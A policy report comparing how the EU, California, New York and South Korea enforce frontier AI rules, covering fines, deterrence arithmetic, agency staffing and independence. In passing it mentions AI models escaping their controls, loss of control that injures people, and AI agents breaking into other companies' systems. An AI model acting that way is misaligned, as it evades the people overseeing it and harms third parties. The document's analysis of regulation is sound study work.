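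### How the Commission fines a developer

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider that has:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignored a request for information or given a false, incomplete or misleading answer;
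- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- refused access to a model for an evaluation.

Lawfare incorrectly gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failures to supply information or access. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets one ceiling for all four kinds of breach. The mistake may come from Article 99, which has similar figures for misleading answers given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine for withholding a document is $600 million, not $200 million. A company therefore can't lower its maximum fine by withholding a document that would reveal a worse breach.

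The text also bears on whether a company can be fined for ignoring a first, "simple" request for information. Article 101 covers any failure to comply with a request under Article 91 and makes no exception for a first one. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, takes the strict view and describes refusing an information request as finable "on its own".

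The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €80 million could in theory be fined nearly a fifth of that, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. For larger companies, the 3% is based on the previous year's turnover, so if turnover triples in a year, the maximum fine is 1% of current turnover.

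Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, investigates, and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can read the rest of the file under strict terms. In setting the amount, the Commission weighs the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice or in a structured dialogue, so signing the Code could lower a later fine.

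The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from when it stops. Each request for information or model access restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

The provider can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine. The court can cancel, reduce or increase it, so an appeal carries some risk for the company.

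### California's civil action

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can recover the civil penalty, and only by suing. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer becomes liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a banned false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, or doesn't follow its own framework.

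Liability for breaking the framework is the most useful of these for an enforcer because a violation is easier to take to court than most questions about frontier AI. If a developer's published framework promises an outside biosecurity test before each major release, and the developer releases a model without one, the attorney general would have to prove the promise and the missing test, but not that the model was dangerous or harmed anyone.

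SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, provided it publishes any material change within 30 days, together with a justification. A company that wanted to skip a test it had promised could therefore amend the framework just before the release and publish the new version weeks later. The attorney general would then have to prove, probably from internal emails, that the old version still applied on the release date. The change would eventually become public, and a false justification might itself break the law.

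Under California's act, a false statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government, which could matter for companies that sell models to the armed forces.

SB 53's penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. New York's penalty clause also covers only large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue could therefore conceal a loss of control that injured people without being liable for a penalty under either statute.

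SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general the power to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. It mentions injunctions only for employees who suffer retaliation after raising a safety concern. But the act says it doesn't limit remedies under existing law, and California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, which can include violations of other statutes. The attorney general could therefore probably seek an order requiring a developer to follow its framework, although the developer would argue that the legislature meant the $1 million penalty to be the only remedy. District attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, so they might seek the same kind of order.

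### New York's two kinds of penalty

In New York, DIGIT can itself penalize a developer only for operating without a current disclosure statement, giving false information in it or not paying its share of DIGIT's costs. After notice and a hearing, it can charge $1,000 for each day of noncompliance, plus the unpaid share, fees and costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

The ban on operating without a statement is much stronger than the penalty. The ban resembles a licence requirement, but the statement need not cover the model's safety, so a developer with a dangerous model can still file one. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns the $1,000 daily penalty in under two seconds, and a full year without a statement would cost it $365,000.

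For more serious violations, the attorney general must bring a civil action. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), which takes effect in January, lists the same violations as California's law, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the statute, a court imposes these penalties, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the attorney general as imposing them. The statute creates no right for private citizens to sue over violations. A developer may argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, which would help it if a customer had removed the safeguards.

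The legislature's original bill was much tougher. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the 2025 bill allowed penalties of up to $30 million and barred companies from deploying a model that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act cut the maximum penalty to $3 million and dropped the ban. New York can now penalise a company for breaking its own safety rules or concealing an incident, but not simply for releasing a dangerous model.

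Like California's, the RAISE Act's penalty clause doesn't mention injunctions, though New York's legislators do include them in other AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Section 1703*, part of a law on AI companion models, expressly lets the attorney general sue to stop unlawful practices and seek up to $15,000 a day. A frontier developer could argue that the legislature left that power out of the RAISE Act on purpose. The state would answer that the act preserves existing remedies, and that the Executive Law already lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality. The Executive Law argument is stronger against a developer that has missed several reports than against one that has made a single reckless release.

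### South Korea's orders and small fines

If an investigation establishes a breach, MSIT can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order can face an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The same maximum applies to a company that doesn't tell users about its use of AI as the act requires, or that fails to appoint a domestic representative.

The act sets no direct fine for neglecting the safety duties on high-performance AI. A developer could skip its risk assessment and pay nothing, as long as it complied when MSIT ordered it to. Under Korea's general law on administrative fines, a company that objects to a fine within 60 days can have a court decide the matter.

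The order therefore matters more than the fine, especially to a company with Korean customers and a reputation to protect. However, an order to stop a breach differs from an order to withdraw a model. If the breach is a missing risk assessment, MSIT can order the company to do one, but it's less clear that it could suspend the service in the meantime. According to the International Trade Administration, a foreign company fined for ignoring an order may also have to appoint a domestic representative, even if it is below the usual thresholds.

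MSIT is deferring most investigations during the grace period. It normally has to investigate before it can establish a breach, so this also delays orders and the fines that depend on them. The exceptions for serious harm also include damage to the nation, Digital Today reports, so MSIT would probably act after a catastrophe. A near miss, such as a model that escaped its controls but hurt nobody, might not qualify. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's director general for AI policy, told reporters that the act "is not regulation" and described it as a benchmark for moving forward globally.

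### What a fine is worth to a $20 billion developer

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected punishment, which gives a simple way to judge a penalty. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the probability of having to pay it, a company that cares only about money will break the rule when G is greater than p × F.

A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in about $385 million a week. If it is deciding whether to skip a week-long safety test, that figure is a rough value for G. The probability p is the chance that an enforcer discovers the breach, pursues it and wins. If the chances of those three steps are 50%, 50% and 40%, p is 10%.

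| Regime | Maximum fine for one breach | Share of turnover | Expected fine if p is 10% | Expected fine if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $600 million | 3% | $60 million | $300 million |
| California | $1 million | 0.005% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
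| South Korea | About $20,000 | 0.0001% | $2,000 | $10,000 |

None of the expected fines reaches the $385 million gain. In the EU, it would take a 64% chance of the maximum fine to match that amount. In the other three places, even a certain fine would be far smaller than the gain. In California, it would take 385 separate violations, each fined the full $1 million.

A week's revenue probably overestimates the gain, because the company's older products keep earning money while it tests the new one. If the delay cost the company only a tenth of a week's revenue, about $38.5 million, a 6.4% chance of the maximum EU fine would be enough to deter it. The American and Korean fines would still be far too small. But the gain could be larger than a week's revenue if a rival released first and kept the customers.

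The result in the EU therefore depends on p, which can't yet be estimated from past cases because the Commission's powers are too new. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened cases within months, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare. The Commission can fine large American companies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes an €890 million fine for Google under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act. It also quotes an open letter from researchers and campaigners who say that the credibility of the AI rules "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". The Commission has also been in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent cyber incidents involving their models, according to The Next Web, and its next steps may give companies their first real evidence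 about p.

Actual fines are also usually lower than the maximum, which lowers every figure in the table.

### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission is a market ban. If the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it loses about $77 million in sales for each week its products are off the market there. After eight weeks, the lost sales exceed the largest possible fine. The Commission's power to restrict a model may therefore deter developers more than its power to fine them. Neither California's nor New York's frontier statute includes an equivalent power, and Korea's power to order a suspension is untested against a frontier developer.

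Repeated violations could make the American penalties larger. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a developer releases ten models in a year without the required summaries, a court would probably count at least ten violations, which carry a maximum penalty of $10 million. The attorney general might argue for more by counting each missing summary or each day separately. Even a hundred violations would cost this developer at most $100 million in California and $298 million in New York, and either amount is less than its revenue in a week.

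A lawsuit can harm a developer beyond the penalty. During discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. An internal message in which a manager dismisses a safety test could become public at trial and be used in other lawsuits by customers, shareholders or injured people. Both state laws leave other legal duties and remedies in place, so victims of an accident can still sue for negligence. A developer's published framework could help them by showing what the company thought a careful developer should do.

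Damages after a catastrophe could be far larger than any fine, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If it has $50 billion in assets, a $50 billion accident and a $500 billion accident cost it the same, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is one reason to regulate catastrophic risk before an accident instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

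Damage to a company's reputation is harder to estimate. A bank or hospital may avoid a supplier that a court has found careless about safety, and employees may leave, but customers who depend on a model may wait for the next version. The regimes also differ in how public their enforcement is. Lawsuits in California and New York are normally public from the day the state files them, whereas the AI Office can hold a private dialogue with a company for months. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the European AI Board of its fines where appropriate, but doesn't itself require the Commission to inform the public.

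### Deciding alone or persuading a judge

Suppose a developer releases a model with a filter meant to block questions about making pathogens more dangerous, and researchers find that the filter barely works. The developer had promised in its own framework to test such filters before release, but never did.

In the EU, the Commission could treat the case as urgent and order the developer to stop supplying the model while it investigates. The developer would have to challenge the order in court, and under the EU treaties a challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision. The model would stay off the market unless a judge lifted the order in the meantime.

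In California, the company could keep selling while the state made its case in court. The attorney general would file a lawsuit, probably ask for a preliminary injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and bring experts to explain the filter to a judge who may never have handled an AI case. The company would bring its own experts. With strong evidence, the state could get an order within weeks, but a contested case could last for years, and the SB 53 penalty would still be at most $1 million per violation.

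The Commission's fast process carries a risk for the company, because the same institution investigates, accuses and decides. Officials who have spent a year building a case may find it hard to admit that they were wrong. The company's right to reply and to see the file reduces this risk, and the court can correct a mistake, though perhaps only after the company has lost a year of European sales of a safe model. In an American lawsuit, the state must convince someone who took no part in the investigation before the company pays anything. An attorney general who wants to avoid losing may therefore bring only cases with clear documentary evidence, such as a missing report, and leave difficult questions about model safety alone.

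Many cases in both systems will probably end in an agreement. A settlement with an attorney general can include promises that the statute couldn't compel, such as outside audits, and a judge can make them enforceable. Settlements may therefore bring the American route closer to the EU's binding commitments than the statutes suggest. But the state's bargaining position is weaker because the company knows how little it would lose at trial.

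The systems also differ in what happens when the enforcer does not pursue a penalty. If the Commission opens a fining case after a complaint from a downstream provider, it must hear the complainant's views before closing the case without a fine. In California and New York, the attorney general can decline to seek the statutory penalty without consulting anyone, and nobody else can sue for it.

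## Staff, budgets and competing tasks

An authority may decline to pursue a case because the evidence is weak or because its staff lack time, and outsiders can rarely tell which. The European Commission has published enough about the AI Office to show roughly how many people there enforce the frontier rules, but California, New York and South Korea have published much less.

### How many people work at the AI Office

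Published staff counts for the European AI Office range from 36 to about 165, mostly because they measure different things. Two are official totals for the whole Office. The European Commission's *European AI Office*, a web page that dates from May 2026 or later, lists more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Around June 2026, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández.

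Virkkunen's total is probably better, because she was answering a direct question about the Office's capacity. The figure of 125 seems out of date, since Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave it in autumn 2025 and The New Indian Express was still giving it in October 2026.

The smaller figures cover parts of the Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the unit that evaluates models, presumably the AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together, which would leave 35 in regulation and compliance. Virkkunen's "over 40" for the safety unit doesn't match Stan's 36. Staff may have left between the two counts, or the counts may treat temporary staff differently, but neither source explains the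 difference.

The largest figure, about 165, is a projection. Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, counted 40 advertised jobs as if the Commission had already filled them, apparently adding them to the old figure of 125.

| Figure | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125 | Autumn 2025, repeated until October 2026 | Whole Office |
| More than 140 | About June 2026 | Whole Office, with over 40 in the safety unit |
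| 36 | July 2026 | The unit that evaluates models |
| 71 | About 1 August 2026 | Safety unit plus regulation and compliance unit |
| About 165 | August 2026 | Whole Office plus 40 jobs not yet filled |

About half of the Office's staff therefore work in the two units that enforce the AI Act, and between 25% and 30% work on the safety of the most advanced models. The other four units deal with robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for what the Commission calls societal good.

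When the Commission announced the AI Office in 2024, it planned for a staff of more than 140, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. A year after its launch, the Office had just over 100 staff (data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*), and it took about two years to reach the planned size.

### Hiring in 2025 and since

Pay was the most obvious difficulty in 2025. Transformer found that the Office advertised jobs at between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn over $1 million. EU staff pay little tax, but the gap remains large after tax. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales left little room to offer more.

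The process was also slow. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, said that some candidates took other jobs during the months-long wait. Only EU citizens could apply, and recruiters faced informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, pointed out that few AI specialists have European citizenship. Many of them move to the United States for the pay, or prefer London or Paris to Brussels. At least two of the Office's staff left for the UK's AI Security Institute that year.

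Even so, the Office recruited some strong people. Its safety unit hired researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute, and the Commission took on 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. But the safety unit had no head from the Office's launch until December 2025, including while the Office drew up the Code of Practice. The job went to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and about 19 months later the Commission announced that Alessandro Abate had the job.

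In autumn 2025 the Office planned to hire 35 more people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. By Virkkunen's figure, it was still up to 20 short of that in June 2026.

### Forty jobs in 2027

The EU's next staff expansion is due after enforcement has begun. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) wrote on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people who would start monitoring AI companies. These are probably among the jobs for about 40 contract staff advertised in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Recruitment for those jobs is planned for 2027, subject to the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel it.

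The Commission still faces most of the hiring obstacles it had in 2025. The jobs start with one-year contracts, which it can extend to six years in total. These terms are unattractive to an experienced evaluator with a permanent job elsewhere, and the six-year limit would force people to leave once they knew the work well. Applicants must also be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass the EU's selection test.

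The Commission wants to hire technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but it doesn't say how many of each. The technology specialists it seeks are well suited to work on catastrophic risk. They include people who can test models, protect model weights, and judge the dangers of loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the Commission fills all 40 jobs and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027.

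That is well below what outsiders have asked for. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in the European Business Review in December 2024 that the two units should have over 200 staff within a year. Both figures rest on workload forecasts that nobody can check until the Office has completed some cases.

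If a thorough evaluation of one model took eight people three months, a safety unit of 40 that did nothing else could complete about 20 a year. If seven leading developers each released four important models a year, there would be 28 to evaluate. The unit also has to read safety frameworks and incident reports, answer the Scientific Panel and talk to companies, so it would have to leave most models to their developers' own tests.

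### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute is the usual benchmark. It began with £100 million (about $135 million), compared with €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the EU's AI Office, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. In August 2025 the institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical.

The two sums may not cover the same period or the same costs, and the institutions do different jobs. The British institute does not fine companies or handle complaints, but it had to compete for the same researchers. It could pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and the government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU could copy much of this without changing the frontier rules, though it would have to amend its staff regulations.

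### What California, New York and South Korea have disclosed

Neither Cal OES nor California's attorney general appears to have published how many people work on SB 53 or how much money the state has set aside for them. Cal OES's *End of Year Legislative Report 2025* (2025) gives some idea of where the law stands among the agency's concerns. SB 53 is one of 49 bills the agency analysed that year, only three of which mention artificial intelligence in their titles. The others cover subjects such as wildfires, landslides, battery fires and the evacuation of pets. The report also tracks SB 69, a bill on an AI program at the attorney general's office, so at least one legislator had considered the office's expertise.

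New York hasn't published a staff or budget figure for DIGIT either, but each large frontier developer owes a pro rata share of the office's operating expenses, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. DFS similarly charges banks and insurers for their own supervision.

A levy on so few companies could fund a large office at little cost to each. If New York employed 160 people, the number that Pour Demain recommends for the EU, at $200,000 each including overheads, the office would cost $32 million a year. Seven companies paying equal shares would owe about $4.6 million each, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every two hours. Cost is therefore no reason for New York to keep DIGIT small, though the companies would have a strong interest in disputing its budget.

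The levy covers the DFS office but not the attorney general's lawyers, who bring the serious cases, so the state could end up with a well-funded office that refers cases to a short-staffed one. If one company stopped operating frontier models in New York, the others would have to pay more or the office would have to shrink.

The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act has no such general fee for model developers, so the AI Office has to compete for money with everything else in the EU budget. This may be one reason the Commission could promise a much bigger team for platforms. Voss noted that Virkkunen had promised 200 people for the Digital Services Act by the end of 2025.

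In South Korea, MSIT doesn't appear to have published how many officials enforce the AI Basic Act or a separate budget for the work.

### Why an agency with many tasks neglects some of them

Staff numbers are a poor guide to how much attention frontier models will receive, because officials also have other work. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), a study of American public agencies, the law professor Eric Biber argues that an agency with several goals will tend to underperform on a goal if outsiders find that goal hard to measure and pursuing it interferes with another goal that is easier to measure.

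His main example is the US Forest Service, which Congress told to manage forests for timber, grazing, recreation, water and wildlife. Timber is easy to count, but wildlife protection is much harder to measure, and critics have long accused the agency of putting timber first.

Economists explain this with a simple model. An official divides a fixed amount of time between a task that superiors can measure and one that they can't, and is rewarded for each hour spent on the first. An official who cares only about the reward spends no time on the second. Real officials also care about doing their jobs well, so they usually neglect the second task only partly.

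In this model, the problem does not depend on officials being lazy or corrupt, and Biber stresses that it can arise even when no industry has captured the agency. He also doubts that agencies can fix it themselves, because they recruit people who believe in the main mission and keep pursuing it.

Preventing a catastrophe fits the first condition almost perfectly. Success means that an accident didn't happen, and nobody can count those.

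The US Minerals Management Service, a well-known cautionary example, collected billions of dollars in royalties from offshore oil companies and also policed the safety of their rigs. The royalty work was easier to measure than the danger of a blowout. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers in 2010, the government split the agency up. But the two jobs were already in separate divisions, and splitting an agency doesn't by itself give it more inspectors.

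Some statistical evidence supports the general claim. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) compares a broad set of US federal agencies and finds that those with more programmes perform worse. It attributes this largely to agencies that have to both support and restrain the same people. The comparison can't rule out that governments give the most tasks to agencies whose work was already difficult, and no one has repeated it for AI regulators.

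### The case for a broad law

Supporters of horizontal laws can answer that a law affecting millions of users gives politicians a reason to fund the enforcer every year, including years without a frontier accident. A computer security specialist who works on chatbot cases can also work on frontier models, and lawyers who handle routine cases learn the procedure before they have to deal with a dangerous model.

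Frontier-only statutes struggle to provide steady work for specialists. Suppose seven large developers are subject to SB 53, and every year each sends four summaries of internal-use risk and releases five new models with transparency reports. Together, Cal OES and the public would receive 63 documents a year, a little more than one a week. One official could read them all, but understanding them would take a biologist, a chemist, a cybersecurity expert and an expert in how models escape human control, each with only a few weeks of work a year. The state would be unlikely to hire any of them full time, and good specialists would be unlikely to stay.

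The British institute is the best evidence against this argument. It has a narrow subject and far more technical staff than any of the four enforcers is known to have, which shows that a government can fund a specialised body generously if it treats advanced AI as a priority. But the institute is a research organisation that chooses its own projects, and an enforcement office that waits for reports would find it harder to keep such staff busy.

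### What the AI Office's first months show

Between 36 and just over 40 of the Office's staff work in its safety unit. That is a minority of the Office, but more people than the American states are known to have. The unit is separate and has its own head, so its staff don't have to divide their time between frontier models and grant programmes.

At first glance, the initial information requests fit the pattern Biber describes, since only the copyright questions have a published count of recipients. A missing training-data summary is also a good target for a busy regulator, because anyone can check whether a summary exists.

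But counting letters understates the safety work, because much of it happens in the compliance dialogues, which leave no public trace. A member of the European Parliament checking the Office's work can count its letters about copyright but has to take the Commission's word on the quality of its safety dialogues.

The Omnibus is likely to test the Office more severely. The Office became responsible for developers' own chatbots and for AI inside the largest platforms on the same day its model powers began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The staff for this work were not in place when it started. The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026) advertised for an administrative assistant whose tasks might include helping to recruit them, and applications closed on 17 August, two weeks after the work had begun.

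These new tasks come with complaints. Anyone can use the Office's complaint tool to report an AI system that it supervises, and from 2 December 2026 the EU will also ban systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. People shown in such images have an urgent and justified claim on officials' time, while no one files a complaint about a model that might help a terrorist in two years. If the Office has too few people for both, managers will find it very hard to justify keeping a team on the terrorism risk.

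The same expansion is also the best evidence for the opposing view, because the Commission is recruiting for the regulation and safety units together and says it will place people partly according to the Office's "evolving needs". After a serious incident, it could move lawyers and engineers from chatbot cases to the frontier model within days. Cal OES probably couldn't, because it has nobody to move. But the Commission could also move people out of safety work just as quickly after a wave of complaints.

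Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks, The New Indian Express reported. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told the same newspaper that the Office needed "far more people and technical expertise". Neither blamed the breadth of the law. The two enforcement units have only 71 people, and this shortage of staff explains most of the risk of neglect.

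### Promoting AI while policing it

The AI Office also has tasks that could conflict with enforcement. It runs programmes to speed up AI adoption in European industry and represents the European Commission in bodies such as the G7 and the OECD. It has set up an expert forum on building frontier AI in Europe. Its members include European developers, and the Commission says the Office will help carry out the forum's recommendations.

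This is the kind of conflict that the 2018 study found most damaging, but it doesn't apply equally to all companies. The Office supervises Mistral, a French developer that signed the Code of Practice, but Mistral is also the kind of company Europe wants more of, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office may therefore be tempted to go easier on European firms, although so far the agents that have broken into other companies' systems have come from firms outside Europe.

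In South Korea the conflict is harder to avoid, because the same act makes MSIT responsible for both supporting the country's AI industry and enforcing the safety rules on it. The ministry can easily announce and count new data centres, but not risk assessments that companies did properly because they might be inspected.

The ministry's grace period is the clearest example of a law's breadth slowing frontier enforcement. The act covers companies that make hospital software, recruitment tools and AI-generated images. Many of them had never dealt with AI rules, so giving them a year to adapt is reasonable. But the grace period also covers the few companies that train high-performance models, which have large legal departments and didn't need the extra time.

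A broad law can delay some of its rules without delaying the others. The EU postponed its high-risk rules but kept the date for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Narrow laws can also start late. New York's RAISE Act takes effect 18 months after the legislature passed it.

### A narrow law inside a broad agency

A law that covers only frontier models doesn't guarantee an agency that concentrates on them. California's law is narrow, but the reports go to Cal OES, which also fights wildfires and coordinates earthquake relief. If a developer sends a puzzling incident report while a fire threatens Los Angeles, the agency will rightly deal with the fire first. The two jobs don't conflict in principle, so Biber's second condition holds only in the weaker sense that they compete for time and money. But there is no sign that any Cal OES official works on frontier AI full time.

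The attorneys general of California and New York also handle consumer fraud, antitrust and much else, and those cases can bring in large settlements for the public. A case under California's SB 53 needs unusual expertise and can bring in at most $1 million per violation. An office that reports its success in dollars recovered would have little reason to start one.

New York's arrangement is a compromise between the two models. DIGIT oversees only frontier developers, writes its own rules and has its own source of funding, so DFS can't quietly spend its budget on banks. It can also draw on DFS's experience, since the department has regulated the cybersecurity of financial companies for almost a decade and has lawyers and investigators who know how to question a reluctant firm. It is not yet known whether DIGIT will also hire people who understand biological weapons or loss of control.

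Separation also has drawbacks. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that dividing conflicting missions inside an organisation can lead to poor coordination, and that ranking them can lead it to neglect the lowest-ranked ones. DIGIT will see a developer's safety reports but may not see consumer complaints about the same company's chatbot, which could be the first sign of a problem with the model.

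Biber's other remedies bring in a second agency. In one version, which he calls "agency as lobbyist", it can comment on the first agency's decisions. The EU's Scientific Panel comes close to this, because it can alert the AI Office to a neglected danger but can't force it to act. In the stronger version, "agency as regulator", the second agency can block the first one's decisions. His example is the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which federal agencies must consult before doing anything that might wipe out an endangered species. None of the four regimes gives anyone that kind of power over its frontier enforcer. Biber warns that the stronger version tends to end in litigation, which would take up the time of the same few specialists.

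## Independence from ministers, companies and foreign pressure

An enforcer with enough staff may still drop a case under pressure from a politician with authority over it, a company it supervises, or a foreign government that can impose tariffs or withhold money. A safeguard against one of these may not protect against the others. For example, an official whom no minister can dismiss may still hope to work for a developer when her term ends.

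The rules on appointments and decisions give a first idea of how exposed each body is to politicians.

| Body | Who chooses its head | Who can replace the head | Who decides on a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission |
| MSIT | President | President | The ministry; a court if the company objects |
| Attorneys general of California and New York | Voters | Voters, every four years | A judge |
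| Cal OES | Governor, with the state senate's consent | Governor | Nobody; it has no power to penalise |
| DFS, which houses DIGIT | Governor, with the state senate's consent | Governor | DFS for faults in registration; a judge for the rest |

Only the attorneys general are elected. None of the heads of the other enforcement bodies has the protection central bankers usually have, a fixed term that politicians can cut short only for serious misconduct.

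### Why scholars call the AI Office a quasi-agency

The Commission created the AI Office by an internal decision in January 2024, and the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission. The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. It has no legal personality, so its decisions are legally the Commission's own.

An ordinary EU agency, such as the European Medicines Agency, has its own legal personality, budget and management board. The AI Office has none of these but does much of the same work. It enforces the model rules, coordinates national authorities and takes part in setting standards. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) therefore call it a "quasi-agency", a body with some operational discretion but no formal independence. They see it as part of "agencification", the long trend of moving EU tasks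 to specialised bodies, and attribute its place inside the Commission mainly to the wish for coordination and consistent policy.

They also warn that the extent of this discretion is still unclear. Their paper is about how regulators learn, and it describes the Office based on the law and earlier scholarship, not on observing how officials handle cases. The label probably fits routine work best. Officials can choose which documents to request, but an order to withdraw a leading American model would almost certainly go to the 27 commissioners, who decide collectively.

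The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. This protects the AI Office from pressure from, for example, a French minister worried about Mistral. It doesn't protect the Office from the commissioners, some of whom are responsible for trade and industry and may have good reasons to avoid a confrontation.

The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 instead called for an AI Office that was an independent EU body with legal personality, although that office would mainly have coordinated national regulators. Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator, told AFP in October 2026 that the Commission must guarantee the Office "political backing, operational independence, resources, and technical staff". In the same report, carried by The New Indian Express, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the rules were "fully fit for purpose" and had already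 made companies hand over information. His quoted remarks did not address who can overrule the Office.

### The independence that national authorities must have

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities, such as an inspectorate that checks AI in lifts, to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Their members must also avoid any action incompatible with their duties. The Act places no explicit duty of independence on the AI Office, which supervises OpenAI and is bound only by the Commission's general duty under the treaties.

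Article 70 is still much weaker than the equivalent rule in the GDPR, which requires data protection authorities to have "complete independence". They may not take instructions from anyone, and governments can dismiss their members only on narrow grounds. Article 70 has no such guarantees, so a government can put its AI authority inside a ministry, as long as the authority handles its cases impartially.

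A 2010 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice explained why formal guarantees of independence matter. The Court found that Germany had broken EU privacy law by letting state governments scrutinise the authorities that supervised private companies. The risk of political interference was enough, without proof that any had occurred, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please the government. The Commission brought the case, but its own AI Office would fail the same test.

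National authorities face less foreign pressure over frontier AI because they don't supervise the models. Company influence may be a greater problem for them, especially where one large employer makes most of the products an authority checks.

### The X case and American pressure

The Commission has yet to fine anyone under the AI Act, so the best evidence of how it responds to objections from the US government comes from the Digital Services Act, which another part of DG CONNECT enforces. The Commission's first fine under that law was against X, Elon Musk's social network.

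The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). Officials expected a decision before the summer break of 2025. That July, *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks* (The Irish Times, 2025) cited three officials who said the Commission would miss that date and probably decide once the trade negotiations with the US became clearer.

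The EU and the US reached a trade deal in late July, but the argument over digital law continued. In August, a joint statement on the deal was delayed because the US wanted to keep open the possibility of concessions on the Digital Services Act, according to Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025). The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, nearly two years after opening the case. One reason was that X's blue checkmarks suggested the company had verified users who had only paid for the mark.

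Politics may not explain the whole delay. Newman (2025), in *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics*, argued that the Commission had become careful about how it communicated but that procedure held up the case. Both explanations can be partly true, since a slow procedure makes it easy to wait for a convenient moment. The officials spoke anonymously, but they were familiar with the case and specific about the link to trade.

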